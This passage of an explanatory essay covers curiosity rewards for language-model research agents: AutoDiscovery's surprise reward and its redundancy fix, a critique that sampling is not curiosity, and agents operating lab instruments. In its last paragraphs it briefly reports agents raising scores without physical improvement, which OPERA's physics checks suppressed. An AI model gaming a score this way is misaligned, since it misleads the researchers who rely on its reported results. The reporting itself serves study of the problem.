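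The signal is probably real. It was also more likely to be real from the start than a random surprise, because earlier studies of the same atlas had suggested a stronger immune response in lobular cancer. Its meaning for patients is less clear. GeekWire's *AI turns up a promising finding in cancer data* reported that the researchers cautioned that it doesn't prove immunotherapy would work.

It is also unclear how much the surprise reward contributed to this finding. An immunotherapy expert wrote the comments, and Majumder and colleagues did not do a run with the same comments but a different reward. They followed up only this finding in depth and expect some of the other surprises to be wrong.

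### Surprises that the program had already explained

The original AutoDiscovery program could reward variations of one true finding as if each were new. Suppose it had shown that a gene is more active in lobular tumours. It might then test the same claim in older patients, younger patients and patients with small tumours. A person would expect these results after seeing the first one. But the program asked the language model for its belief as if none of the earlier tests had happened, so each variation could count as a new surprise.

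In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (June 2026), Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues measured how often this happens. Before asking for the model's belief in a hypothesis, they showed it the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the number of surprises fell from 85 to about 53, a net drop of 37 per cent. More than half of the original surprises disappeared, but the earlier results also misled the model into new ones, equal to 16 per cent of the original number.

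Human experts found less redundancy. They agreed that earlier findings were informative about 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience (30 per cent) and 8 of 32 in social science (25 per cent).

The obvious repair was to reward only what still surprised the model after it had seen the earlier results. On its own, this made no consistent difference to the number of such surprises. The reward influenced which branch the program extended, but the program still picked at random from the untested hypotheses on that branch. The researchers therefore changed the choice of hypothesis in three ways:

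- The program discards a hypothesis if earlier results shift the model's belief in it by more than 0.2.
- Among the remaining hypotheses, it picks the one least similar to those already tested.
- It removes near-duplicates during the search instead of at the end.

Together, these changes increased the number of remaining surprises by 31 per cent, or about 41 per run of 500 hypotheses. About half the gain came from removing duplicates.

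The repair does not check whether the earlier findings were true, and it could make a false one harder to correct. If a fluke enters the list of results, the program may discard a hypothesis that would have exposed it, because the question now appears settled. A search that avoids redundancy will also tend to avoid repeats, which are redundant by design. The researchers acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting when there is stronger or conflicting evidence. A laboratory could avoid this by reserving part of the budget for confirmation experiments that are chosen without the curiosity reward.

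### Whether sampling counts as curiosity

The underlying cause of the redundant surprises is that the weights of AutoDiscovery's language model never change, whereas Schmidhuber's curious controller was supposed to move on from a surprise once its model had learned to predict it. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, November 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, objects more generally to calling language-model agents curious, arguing that most of them only vary how they sample from a fixed model. Raising the randomness of the output, generating many candidates or searching a tree of ideas can all produce variety without the agent getting any better at predicting its environment.

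They count an agent as curious only if it predicts how the environment will respond to its actions, improves those predictions through interaction, chooses actions because it expects them to improve its predictions, and keeps what it has learned after the text leaves the model's context window (the limited amount of text it can process at once). An open-ended curious agent must also decide for itself what to investigate. In their example of studying a new material, an agent that merely samples would generate varied hypotheses and test them in arbitrary order. A curious agent would keep several competing hypotheses, run the experiment that best distinguishes them, and use the result to choose the next experiment.

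A language model can learn from its context, since earlier results can improve its later predictions. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the first two requirements, but they argue that it doesn't make the agent choose informative actions and that the improvement lasts only while the text remains in the context.

They judge AutoDiscovery fairly favourably. They count it among the systems that base their next action on what they expect to learn, and say it comes closest to open-ended curiosity, although people still supply the datasets. They object that its results stay in the search tree without updating a model. The June repair partly addresses this objection, because stored results now change the model's stated beliefs and the choice of the next test.

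The dispute is partly about the definition of a word, and an agent that met the definition could still behave badly. Amayuelas and colleagues describe the noisy-TV problem, but they also accept prediction error, the reward that causes it, as one way to choose informative actions. In one system they discuss, prediction error worked better than learning progress because learning progress was hard to estimate. The tests they propose would be more useful than the label. One measures whether an agent that has interacted with the environment predicts new observations better than one that hasn't, so an agent that had spent its time on noise would fail.

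### Agents that operate instruments

Language-model agents now run physical experiments, but few choose their own goals. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that people prescribed both the goal and the tools in the laboratory demonstrations it reviews. People also prescribed both in *Vision-Language Agents for Active Perception in Optics Laboratories* (2026), where agents adjusted real optical equipment using camera images and a goal stated in words.

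The clearest exception is the Qiushi Discovery Engine, described in *End-to-end autonomous scientific discovery on a real optical platform* (2026). In an open-ended study that took 3,242 language-model calls and 1,242 tool calls, it proposed an optical mechanism similar to a core operation in the neural networks behind language models, then confirmed it by experiment. This shows that an agent with an open-ended goal can reach a real result on physical equipment, but one success can't show how often such agents get distracted.

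No known report describes a language-model agent getting stuck on noise in a physical laboratory, but agents have failed there in other ways. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026), agents preparing the tip of a real microscope noticed when it behaved abnormally but could not identify the cause from the available observations. An agent rewarded for surprise would have had a reason to keep observing that behavior. *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026) describes the decision such an agent would face about whether an unexpected feature deserves further investigation or is consistent with noise.

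Some agents explore too little. In the simulated laboratory of *EmbodiedLab* (2026), agents measured at most one design in 80 per cent of the runs meant to find the best one. In *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing* (2025), agents without a specific objective investigated two simulated systems and reasoned moderately well about the results, but only when their instructions told them to use enough experiments. A curiosity reward might help such agents, but it would also bring back the risk of distraction.

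Some evidence suggests that physical checks can stop an agent from chasing a misleading score. *OPERA* (2026) compares the instrument's behaviour with what physics predicts and returns the mismatch to the agent. Across three optical tasks, this feedback suppressed score increases that came without physical improvement. The agents had set targets, so the result does not cover open-ended exploration. A direct test would give an agent an open-ended goal, make one region of the instrument's range deliberately noisy, as Chowdhury and colleagues did with their corrupted spectra, and count how many measurements the agent takes there.
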